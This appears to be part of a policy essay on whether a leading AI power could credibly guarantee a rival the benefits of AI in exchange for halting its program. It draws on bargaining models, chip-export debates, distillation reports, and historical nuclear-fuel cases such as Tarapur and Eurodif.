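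| Finished products, such as medicines | Real, but limited to certain fields | Not once the target has them or can make them | Almost none |
| Narrow models | High within one field | Easily over a network, hardly at all if it gives the weights | Little, though some have military uses |
| Monitored API access | High across the economy, depending on restrictions | Within hours | Moderate, through copying and research help |
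| Older general models | Low at first, higher if the target's own work stands still | Easily over a network, hardly at all if it gives the weights | Low at first, rising with the gap |
| Inference compute | Very high while chips are scarce | Easily if rented, hardly at all if sold | High if the chips can also train models |
| Weights of the best models | Very high, especially with enough chips | Almost never | Very high |
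| A say in decisions | Low for advice, very high for a veto | It can ignore a vote, but the target would notice | Little, unless voting requires technical secrets |

### Why second place may be unacceptable

The target may care more about its relative position than about how well off it is. Suppose the coercer's economy is worth 150 and the target's 100, and both would double without a deal. Under a guarantee, the target's economy triples to 300 while the coercer's quadruples to 600. The target is 100 better off than without a deal, but its economy is now half the size of the coercer's instead of two-thirds. Its finance minister might recommend the guarantee and its defence minister might oppose it, even if both correctly predict these figures.

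Justen's case for sharing power starts from the problem that if China stopped developing extremely advanced AI, it would give up its best protection against American superiority in return for benefits that the United States could later withdraw. China's leaders would therefore want something that remained useful even if the United States broke its word, probably model weights, military technology or real authority over what the United States does. But model weights and military technology would also help China restart the program it had agreed to stop.

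A benefit guarantee therefore has trouble reassuring both sides at once. Medicines and monitored access would do little to ease China's fear of military subordination. Model weights and large numbers of chips would make subordination less likely, but would undo much of what the coercion had achieved. A veto over American AI decisions might avoid this problem, since it could protect China without helping it train anything. However, it would also limit the United States, which might ignore it in a crisis.

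Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI development under a deal that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Like Justen, they doubt that China would accept inferiority, but they rely on pressure and a mutual slowdown, whereas Justen would share power. A mutual slowdown addresses the fear of subordination more directly than a gift of AI services does, because it also restrains the United States. The threat of throttling could still undermine a slowdown, since Beijing could see it as the containment it already suspects.

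Some Chinese comments support their premise. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who said that Americans for and against slowing AI both want to contain China and keep American technological dominance. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Neither source reports what China's leaders would accept in a negotiation, and a government expecting to bargain has good reason to let its commentators sound unyielding.

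It is also unclear how much China wants to be first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes the American belief that the two countries are already racing to superintelligence, and observes that China is not obviously speaking or acting in public as if it were trying to win. A government that mainly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals might readily give up the most advanced research in return for good models and enough chips. But China could keep a serious superintelligence project secret. The word "permanently" also matters in Goldstein and Salib's claim, because China might accept second place for five years if the agreement then let it catch up.

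### When a partial benefit could be enough

The best reply to the objection is that a benefit can be useful even if it doesn't resolve the target's fears. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They concede that reassurance would probably fail if rivals were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to trample them. But real governments are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to trample them. They may also expect any American advantage to be temporary.

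Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give some country overwhelming power. If it can, they see a 50% chance that the United States gets that power first, and a 60% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is 15%. If sharing AI's benefits makes American intentions look somewhat better and lowers the last figure to 40%, the overall risk falls to 10%. Leaders who would start a preventive war if the risk reached 12% would no longer start one, even though they still didn't trust the United States.

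A small benefit could make that difference, but only for a government already close to attacking. Patell and Guest share Yoder's worry that an aggressive state might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Offers of money would do little to allay that worry, because if AI makes the coercer far richer, payments that look enormous today could become trivial to it.

Patell and Guest also want only to stop a rival from starting a war, whereas a state offering a benefit guarantee wants the rival to give up its own most advanced AI work. A rival may become confident enough not to attack long before it feels safe enough to give up that work. Partial benefits are therefore more promising as a way to reassure a rival than as the only compensation for giving up its AI program.

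### How access leaks capability

A target can copy some of a model's capabilities without seeing its weights. It can send the model millions of requests, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This technique, called distillation, spares the target much of the work of discovering how to develop those capabilities itself.

Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models in this way. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned the practice, and the White House has published a memo on it. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" that Chinese AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves them from building their own sources of training data.

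These reports give clearer evidence that copying happens than of how much it matters. Anthropic also credits China's progress to talented researchers and gaps in American chip controls, and it does not estimate how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. A copier also needs a good deal of computing power of its own.

Much of the copying went through fraudulent accounts, so refusing official access does not prevent it. A guarantee would give the coercer known customers whose use it could monitor and limit, but it would also create much more traffic for copiers to hide in. If ten million people in the target country each asked ten questions a day, the model would produce 100 million answers daily. Someone collecting ten million answers to train a copy would add only a tenth of one day's traffic, and could spread the requests over a year.

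Access to a good model can also directly help the target do AI research. Anthropic says that Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research. The coercer could make the model refuse such work, but the programming skills needed to train a new AI are also needed for hospital records and factory software. A ban strict enough to stop the research would make the service much less useful to ordinary companies, while a looser one would let the forbidden program get skilled help from the model, which would improve with each upgrade.

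Chips present a similar problem because many chips that run models can also train them. In one common training method, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into running the model, so an inspector who saw it answering millions of mathematics questions could not easily tell whether it was serving students or being trained.

Anthropic describes several ways Chinese developers have gained access to restricted chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The US government and media reported that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American rules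 did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

These cases show how much Chinese companies want chips for training, but not how often a buyer would break a promise to use chips only for running models, because the companies had made no such promise. The Southeast Asian case suggests that the data centre's owner has to check how customers use the chips, even when the chips are outside the target's territory.

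The more compute the target has, the faster it could catch up by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the United States and China, during which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. A follower that is six months behind and secretly resumes development needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stayed paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a coercer that supplied more chips each year would have to keep improving its inspections, even if the target never cheated.

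### The argument over selling to China

The United States has already moved back and forth on selling China advanced chips. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it also approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. These were commercial deals that gave the American treasury a cut and did not require China to limit its AI program, so they are poor evidence of what China would do in return for a guarantee.

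A coercer can turn its own restrictions into something to offer. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI warn that leading states might introduce new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. The target would probably see renewed sales as the end of a punishment rather than a gift.

Anthropic opposes such sales. In its paper, the company calls for tighter chip controls, action against smuggling and remote access to chips, and penalties for distillation. It argues that China's government would use more powerful AI for repression, cyberattacks and war, and that a close race would push companies on both sides to neglect safety. Anthropic hopes to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects cooperation on safety to go better when the lead is large. A Chinese official could fairly object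 that this makes cooperation depend on China accepting the inferior position it fears.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions. Chinese models compete with its own, often at lower prices, and Chinese companies would compete with it for scarce chips. Phil Kerpen (2026), who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, makes a similar complaint about AI companies that fear Chinese competition and lobby against chip sales. This interest is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about how much difference distillation makes. It doesn't make the company's facts wrong, and some of them come from prosecutors and news reports.

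Defence companies have also gained from the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the heads of Palantir and Scale AI promoted the idea of a race with China while their companies won large military contracts, though the timing doesn't prove that the warnings won the contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, also co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage.

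Those who favour selling have interests too, most obviously Nvidia, but their case doesn't depend on trusting China. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that worldwide dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage, and that American households benefit from cheaper electronics. Kerpen thinks the United States should lead by making better products, not by obstructing other countries. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defends selling chips that are worse than the best American ones by some margin, and raising the permitted level as technology improves. It criticises a fixed limit, under which the permitted chips would fall further behind every year.

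That sliding scale could suit a benefit guarantee because the target would receive better chips every year while the coercer stayed ahead. But it would keep the target permanently behind, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that.

The number of chips may matter as much as their quality. An analyst writing about the H200 decision for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling China millions of the chips could upend the AI race, whereas selling limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage would have much milder effects. Small shipments are a sensible way to limit leakage, but they would also do less for China's economy, and each one would remind China that the supply could stop.

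China may not want American chips if buying them gives the United States leverage over it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the American hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. According to CEPA, a think tank, China's internet regulator told the country's technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A coercing state therefore cannot assume that a rival government will accept a benefit just because the rival's companies want it.

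### What the United States has shared with rivals

The United States has given rivals sensitive nuclear safety technology for its own protection, because an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war that neither side wanted. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied why the United States helped some nuclear states prevent such explosions and refused to help others.

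In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about basic methods for keeping control of nuclear weapons. These included permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Officials could easily explain the general idea without revealing how American weapons worked. The United States withheld more complex safety technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests, although it had reasons to want both countries' weapons secure. It shared complex methods with Russia from the mid-1990s.

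Ding attributes the difference mainly to the complexity of the technology. People can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a document. A complex system also depends on practical knowledge that specialists learn by working together. To do that, they need enough trust to help each other without giving away secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust through regular cooperation after the Cold War. Similar contacts with China were more limited and collapsed in the late 1990s amid accusations of nuclear spying.

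Four cases are too few to separate the effects of technical difficulty from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and unusually open to American help, and it already had a huge arsenal, so the United States risked less by sharing with it than with China or Pakistan. The cases also concern technology that made both sides safer and gave the recipient little economic benefit, so they are better evidence of what rivals can exchange than of what rivals will give up in return.

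RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of nuclear locks to AI, and warns that technical help with safety could also improve China's AI capabilities. For instance, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also more useful for almost any task. RAND suggests that sharing ways of managing risk and reporting incidents may be safer. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 fits this advice. More complex cooperation would require the two countries' scientists to know and trust each other first, but a government preparing to sabotage its rival's AI laboratories is unlikely to let its own researchers spend years working in them.

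## Would the coercer keep its promise once its lead had grown?

A benefit guarantee would have to last for years, and the coercer's lead would probably grow in that time because the target has stopped its most advanced AI work. At first the coercer provides the benefits because the target could otherwise race or fight back. Later the target may be too far behind to do either, and the coercer would no longer need to provide benefits in exchange for its restraint.

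This problem would remain even if the target knew that the coercer sincerely intended to keep its word, because the target could still expect the coercer's interests to change as its power grew.

### Promises under shifting power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that nobody can enforce the settlement. A rising state can promise to be moderate later, but it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

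Fearon applies this to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, whatever its motives, and Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

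Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Suppose two states are dividing a stream of benefits. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* today and *p* + Δ tomorrow, and a war would destroy a share *d* of the benefits. If the declining state fights today, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of the benefits. If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least what it could win by fighting later, which is (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and the declining state can keep only the rest. If both states care mostly about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting now when

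Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

For example, suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy 20% of the benefits. The declining state can expect 40% of the benefits if it fights now. If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 70%, the declining state can get up to 44% by waiting, so it waits. If that chance will rise to 80%, it can get at most 36% by waiting, so it fights now.

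In the second case, the rising state would promise its rival 41% to prevent the war, because it would keep 59% and could expect only 40% from fighting today. But tomorrow it could expect 64% from fighting, so it would break the promise, and the declining state knows this.

Powell finds that bargaining fails when power shifts are large and rapid. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two states can keep adjusting the terms and avoid war. A breakthrough in AI could shift power too suddenly for that. The state offered a benefit guarantee may be considering racing rather than war, but it has the same reason to act before its position gets worse.

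Fearon mentions that the rising state could solve this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too. The equivalent for AI would be to give the rival some of the knowledge behind the leader's advantage.

### A deal that keeps the rival within reach

Stafford and Trager's reading of the nuclear treaty as a trade rests partly on this reasoning. They built a mathematical model of such a deal in a draft dated July 2022. The draft is marked preliminary, and there appears to be no later version.

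In the model, two states learn about AI one discovery at a time. One state, the leader, starts with more discoveries than the other, the laggard, and the gap is the difference between their totals. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research doesn't always produce a discovery, so a lucky laggard can overtake the leader.

The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that lies at an unknown point. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being that breakthrough. From then on, the state that got there first benefits in every period and the other is harmed.

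Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leader gets the whole benefit of a discovery while only it has it, and the two states split the benefit equally once both do. So when the leader passes on a discovery, it loses half of the discovery's value from then on. Research can also cause accidents and other failures, which harm both states no matter which one caused them. The laggard can adopt the leader's older discoveries without this risk, because the leader has already tested them.

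Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap therefore stays the same until the leader reaches transformative AI, and it keeps that final discovery to itself. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both states suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting.

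No court enforces the deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the two states go back to racing and never cooperate again. The deal holds only while a permanent return to racing would hurt whichever state broke it.

Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with the following values. They set the cost of one period's research at 1 and measure other costs and benefits against it.

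| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit next period is worth, as a fraction of the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a state's research yields a discovery in a given period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery at the frontier reaches transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λϕ | Expected harm to each state per period from one state's research: the cost of a failure (λ) times its probability (ϕ) | 0.25 |
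| α | Total benefit per period from one ordinary discovery | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's benefit per period after transformative AI | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period after transformative AI | 4 |

With these values, the laggard breaks the deal at a gap of 1, both states keep it at a gap of 2, and the leader breaks it at a gap of 3 or more. The laggard's chances in an open race help explain why. Under the model's rules, it would win about 35% of races that began at a gap of 1, 24% at a gap of 2, and 17% at a gap of 3. The laggard won't give up a 35% chance of winning, but once its chance falls to 17%, it isn't enough of a threat to make the leader go on sharing.

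Solving the model with the same values reproduces this pattern and shows that the margins are narrow. The table gives the laggard's expected payoff at the start of a period and the leader's just after it has made a discovery. Both payoffs exclude what each side would receive either way from knowledge it already has.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
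|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

A larger gap makes withholding worth more to the leader, because the race that follows is safer for it. The value of sharing is the same at every gap, because the deal keeps the gap constant. At a gap of 3, the leader gains only about 0.5 by breaking the deal, or half the cost of one period's research, but that is enough to make breaking it the better choice.

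Lower stakes prevent cooperation here. If losing the race does 1 unit of harm per period instead of 4, the laggard has less to fear from coming second and accepts the deal at any gap. But the leader also has less to fear from losing, so it withholds its discoveries at every gap. Stafford and Trager conclude that when ordinary AI is moderately valuable, the deal works only if the stakes are high and the gap is neither too small nor too large. If ordinary AI is valuable enough, the deal fails at every gap.

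When ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if it is offered nothing. That avoids a dangerous race, so it might satisfy a coercer that cares only about safety. But the target would get neither its own program nor a share of anyone else's, the outcome a benefit guarantee is supposed to prevent.

The basic model also assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. In one extension, the laggard can do research secretly, although a failure would reveal it. In another, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. Deals are harder to reach in both cases but still possible for some parameter values. Under the fixed schedule, bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal can collapse even if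 both sides are honest.

### Money and access

A benefit guarantee might offer money instead of knowledge. Stafford and Trager find that payments can work but sometimes fail where sharing knowledge would succeed. The laggard learns nothing from a payment, so the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. As the laggard becomes less of a threat, the leader is willing to pay less.

Suppose that at a gap of 6 the laggard would no longer race, so the leader could safely stop paying. At a gap of 5, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees that payments will stop working at a gap of 5, and stops making them at 4. The laggard foresees this too and starts racing at 3. Once both states have reasoned back to the beginning, they make no deal.

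Payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off, because the laggard can then be confident that the money will run out before the race is decided. AI discoveries do come quickly today, but transformative AI may not be far off. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough that the laggard prefers to take them, and payments sometimes succeed where sharing knowledge fails. Paying everything at once doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

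In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention a third way to compensate the laggard: letting it use the technology without learning how it works, for example through an API. They don't model this, but their reasoning about payments partly applies. If a target with API access keeps its promise to stop its own advanced research, it falls further behind each year, and the coercer has less reason to keep the service running.

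Unlike payments, API access may earn the coercer's companies a profit, which would give the coercer a reason to keep providing it that doesn't depend on the target's ability to race. Payments stop only because the leader eventually no longer wants to make them. But profit is a limited safeguard, because once the target has no good alternative, the coercer could raise prices or restrict the service without cutting it off.

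The target can also learn from the models it uses, by copying their answers or having them help with research. The gap then grows more slowly, so the target keeps some of its ability to resume racing. But the coercer will try to prevent copying, and the better it protects its models, the less reason it will eventually have to keep its promise.

### What a strike would do to the bargain

Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future research, so any conclusion about coercion is an inference from their model. In the model, the leader shares because the laggard could otherwise race. Sabotage would weaken that threat, so delaying the target's program would also weaken the promise offered in return.

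In the example, both states keep the deal when the gap between them is 2 discoveries. A strike that sets the target back by one discovery widens the gap to 3, where the coercer gains by withholding the promised benefits. This is so even if the coercer made its offer sincerely and its intentions haven't changed.

Sabotage usually destroys chips and buildings, though, and leaves the target's scientists with what they already know. The model doesn't measure computing power separately, so the closest way to represent this damage is to lower the target's chance of making discoveries. Suppose a strike leaves the gap at 2 but permanently cuts that chance from 40% to 30% per period. Withholding is then worth 37.3 to the coercer, and sharing is worth 26.8. With the lower chance, withholding is better even at a gap of 1, so damage to the target's research capacity can give the coercer a reason to break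 its promise even if no knowledge is destroyed. The two states might still agree on a less generous deal, but then the target should expect the coercer to reopen the terms after a successful strike.

A strike can also make a deal possible. At a gap of 1, the target refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. If sabotage widens the gap to 2 without slowing the target's later research, both states gain by cooperating. A defender of coercion could argue that this is the purpose of a limited strike, but the coercer would have to set the target back by just the right amount, and a government can't measure a rival's progress that precisely or control the effects of an attack.

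A coercer that set the target back too far could give some knowledge back, but in this example it has reason to do so only if the excess is small. If the strike had opened a gap of 3, the coercer could hand over one discovery, hold the gap at 2, and expect a payoff of 26.8, compared with 26.0 from racing. If the strike had opened a gap of 4, it would have to hand over two discoveries and could expect 18.2, compared with 27.3 from racing.

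These figures show the direction of the effect but can't be applied to real countries. Nobody knows whether a six-month American lead over China corresponds to a gap of 2 or 20, and the result depends on unmeasured values.

Adding coercion to Stafford and Trager's model would probably make the promise even weaker. The leader in the model can respond to a laggard's research only by racing, and it shares knowledge partly to avoid that race. A state that could destroy each new project with little expense or risk would have little reason to share anything. If large AI projects are as easy to disable as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the threat that persuades the target to negotiate also reduces the coercer's need to share the benefits.

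Sabotage that widens the coercer's lead can make its promise harder to believe, but it can also make the target's own promise easier to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether a leader could discover and respond to a follower's secret research before the follower caught up. In its main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Reducing either this flow or the follower's own research gives the leader more time to respond.

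That model also shows how a fairer agreement, in which both states pause their most advanced work, can weaken over time. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster a cheating state can advance. For about the first 19 months in the example, both states gain enough from the agreement to pay for the necessary monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to about 32 months. A benefit guarantee has a further weakness because the coercer doesn't pause, so its lead can grow without any cheating.

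### Fear of accidents

A leader may keep sharing because it fears what a desperate rival might do. Failures harm both states in Stafford and Trager's model, so the leader benefits when the laggard stops experimenting. If the harm is large enough, the leader shares no matter how far behind the laggard is. In the example, the expected harm from each state's research is 0.25 per period. Raising it to about 0.30 would restore the deal at a gap of 3, and anything above 0.45 would preserve it at every gap.

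The coercer's promise is more reliable if it is sincerely worried about safety. Such a coercer believes the harm is high, and the fear that led it to threaten the target's program would also give it a lasting reason to provide the benefits. A coercer that cared only about winning would have no such reason once the target had fallen far enough behind. The target still has to work out which kind of coercer it faces.

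However, this fear gives the coercer a reason to keep its promise only if it persists after the strike. If sabotage leaves the target unable or unwilling to continue, its program is no longer likely to cause an accident. In a separate model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. A strike that opened a wide gap might therefore reduce the danger that gave the coercer a reason to share the benefits. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that a state that is behind may be tempted to cut corners to catch up. That temptation would sustain the coercer's fear as long as the target still hoped to compete.

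Fear of a shared disaster gives the coercer the most reason to keep its promise when the target could still run a dangerous program and would restart it if the benefits stopped. In the race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a worse possible disaster doesn't make either state more cautious about deploying its AI, because waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely. A successful benefit guarantee would change this, because the target's restraint would reduce the danger and the coercer would lose that protection by breaking the deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly predicts that agreements will be more stable the more they reduce the chance of catastrophe.

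### Retaliation and reputation

A nuclear-armed target can punish a broken promise regardless of its progress in AI. In Powell's model, the rising state can demand less when war would be more destructive. If the rising state's chance of winning grows to 80% but a war would destroy half the benefits instead of a fifth, the declining state can keep up to 60% instead of 36%. The declining state also has much less reason to start a war early, since fighting at even odds would bring it only 25%.

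AI might weaken this protection by helping the leader destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could do this. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level and meet several demanding technical conditions at the same time. A state with a large lead in AI could remain vulnerable to its rival's missiles for a long time.

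But nuclear weapons protect some promises better than others. The coercer might believe that China would risk nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but is much less likely to believe that China would do so because an American company had cut off a model or raised its price. For a smaller breach like this, the target needs a proportionate response, such as restricting exports the coercer depends on or sabotaging a data centre. These responses might enforce a promise of benefits, but each could also start a wider conflict, and the coercer might become better at defending against them as its AI improved.

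Ending API access would be a highly visible breach, and other countries could also punish the coercer by refusing to trust it. That would matter to a coercer that wants AI agreements with other governments. If its lead were modest and other countries could buy from another supplier, that risk might be enough to make it keep the service running.

Patell and Guest think concern for its reputation probably wouldn't be enough by itself to make the coercer's promise credible once its lead had grown. Countries hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, in which a state that cheats today expects to suffer for it later. A state with overwhelming power might care much less about how others responded. Its leaders might also change, or come to want things they hadn't wanted when they were weaker. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter, because a state might prefer being prosperous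 and respected to being a tyrant over others.

The coercer's customers may also do little to hold it to its promise. If most of the world depended on its models, governments that objected to its treatment of the target would risk losing their own access.

### If the lead becomes decisive

Treaties, reputations and agreed penalties all work by leaving a state worse off if it breaks a promise. They may fail if the coercer's lead becomes decisive, meaning that it can impose its will on other states indefinitely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. No outside power could then make it honour its earlier agreements. The essay argues that rivals would much prefer a share of the resulting wealth to nuclear war if they could trust the promise.

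The same difficulty arose in a series of simulation games about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) identifies getting the parties to honour their agreements as a central challenge for sharing AI's benefits. In its example, China promises to let Western states build their own systems if it develops radically transformative AI first, and it is unclear what would stop China from reneging. Americans who would doubt that promise can see why China might doubt a similar one from the United States.

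A large sacrifice in advance would not prove the coercer's good faith either, if both sides were certain it would gain a decisive lead. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid being attacked before it is ready. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make. Earlier models of reassurance rely on hostile states losing more by cooperating than benign ones do, but here the gain from pretending to be benign may be large enough to offset the difference.

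This is an extreme case, and a government can't be sure that any lead will become decisive. A coercer that expects its advantage to last only a few years will still need other states' cooperation later, and has to consider how a rival that catches up might treat it. The target can rely less on any ordinary promise if it expects the lead to be large and long-lasting.

Uncertainty about who will win can also make a deal easier to reach. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a case in which the United States and China each believe they have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If both would rather have a guaranteed share of the future than gamble on all or nothing, they could agree in advance that the winner will share its resources. Someone would still have to make the winner share, but both sides would have a reason to design strong enforcement,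 because either might need it. A strike that badly damages one side's program makes it clearer who will lose, so the coercer has less reason to agree to terms that would bind the winner.

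## Would accepting access make the rival dependent?

Even without a decisive lead, a coercer can exploit a benefit guarantee if the target has come to rely on the benefits. When a country accepts AI services from a rival, the country's companies, hospitals and ministries reorganise their work around those services. The better the services are and the longer they last, the more it would hurt to lose them.

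### How a gain becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the general argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade supplies a country with useful goods, including ones it needs for war. It also gives the country influence over its trading partners, because the country can threaten to stop trading, and a partner that gains a lot will make concessions to prevent that. The same gains that attract a partner to the trade therefore make it dependent.

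Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, and Bulgaria for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, which left them with no other buyer who would pay as much. An AI guarantee on very good terms could make a rival dependent in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

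In Hirschman's account, a country is also more dependent the longer and more painful it would be to adjust if trade stopped, and the stronger the domestic groups whose income depends on the trade. Adjusting to the loss of AI could be especially hard. A company that uses a model for its bookkeeping stops hiring junior accountants, and after several years it may have nobody who can do the work without the model.

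Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target's economy produces 100 a year without foreign AI, and that the coercer's services add 2 in the first year and 2 more each year after that, reaching 20 in the tenth. A cut-off in the first year would lose the target only the 2, because companies still employ people who can do the work. By the tenth year many of those people and their old software are gone, so a cut-off would push output from 120 down to 90 until the target had rebuilt what it lost. If the coercer then demanded concessions worth 25 a year, the target would do better to concede and keep 95 than to fall to 90, but it would be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer and still produced 100.

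The same numbers also support accepting. Over ten years the services add 110 in total, and a cut-off would leave output 10 a year below its original level. The cut-off would have to last 11 years, with no recovery, to cancel the earlier gains. A finance minister could reasonably recommend the offer even if they expected the coercer to break its word eventually. The objection is mainly political, because the coercer gains a new threat that is cheaper to carry out than sabotage, is less likely to start a war, and grows as the rival benefits more from the guarantee.

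The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this reasoning to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected most Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

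A government whose companies serve AI models over a network could have both kinds of power over foreign customers. The supply of AI is less concentrated than that of international payments, since companies in at least two countries sell capable models. But a benefit guarantee would concentrate the target's supply, because the target would use the coercer's models while holding back its own.

### Tarapur and Eurodif

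In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two power reactors that General Electric would build at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India agreed to run them only on American fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which stopped fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused to open its other facilities because the original agreement had required inspections only at Tarapur. President Jimmy Carter pushed through another shipment in 1980 against the advice of the American nuclear regulator, and the Senate let it go ahead by two votes.

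In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France later adopted stricter export rules of its own, and India turned to China and then to Russia. The reactors kept running, though sometimes below full power to make the fuel last. When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it insisted on being able to stockpile fuel in case the supply was interrupted again.

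India had given the United States a serious reason to change its terms. But Congress, which had not negotiated the original agreement, made the change 15 years into a 30-year promise. An AI guarantee would face the same risk, and legislators understand the dangers of AI much less well than they understood those of uranium in 1978.

Iran invested in a foreign enrichment plant but never received enriched uranium from it. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led project to build the plant at Tricastin in southern France. It also took an indirect 10% stake, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear projects, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its money back. It later claimed its share of the uranium as well, but France refused to deliver it. The two countries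 settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran kept its stake.

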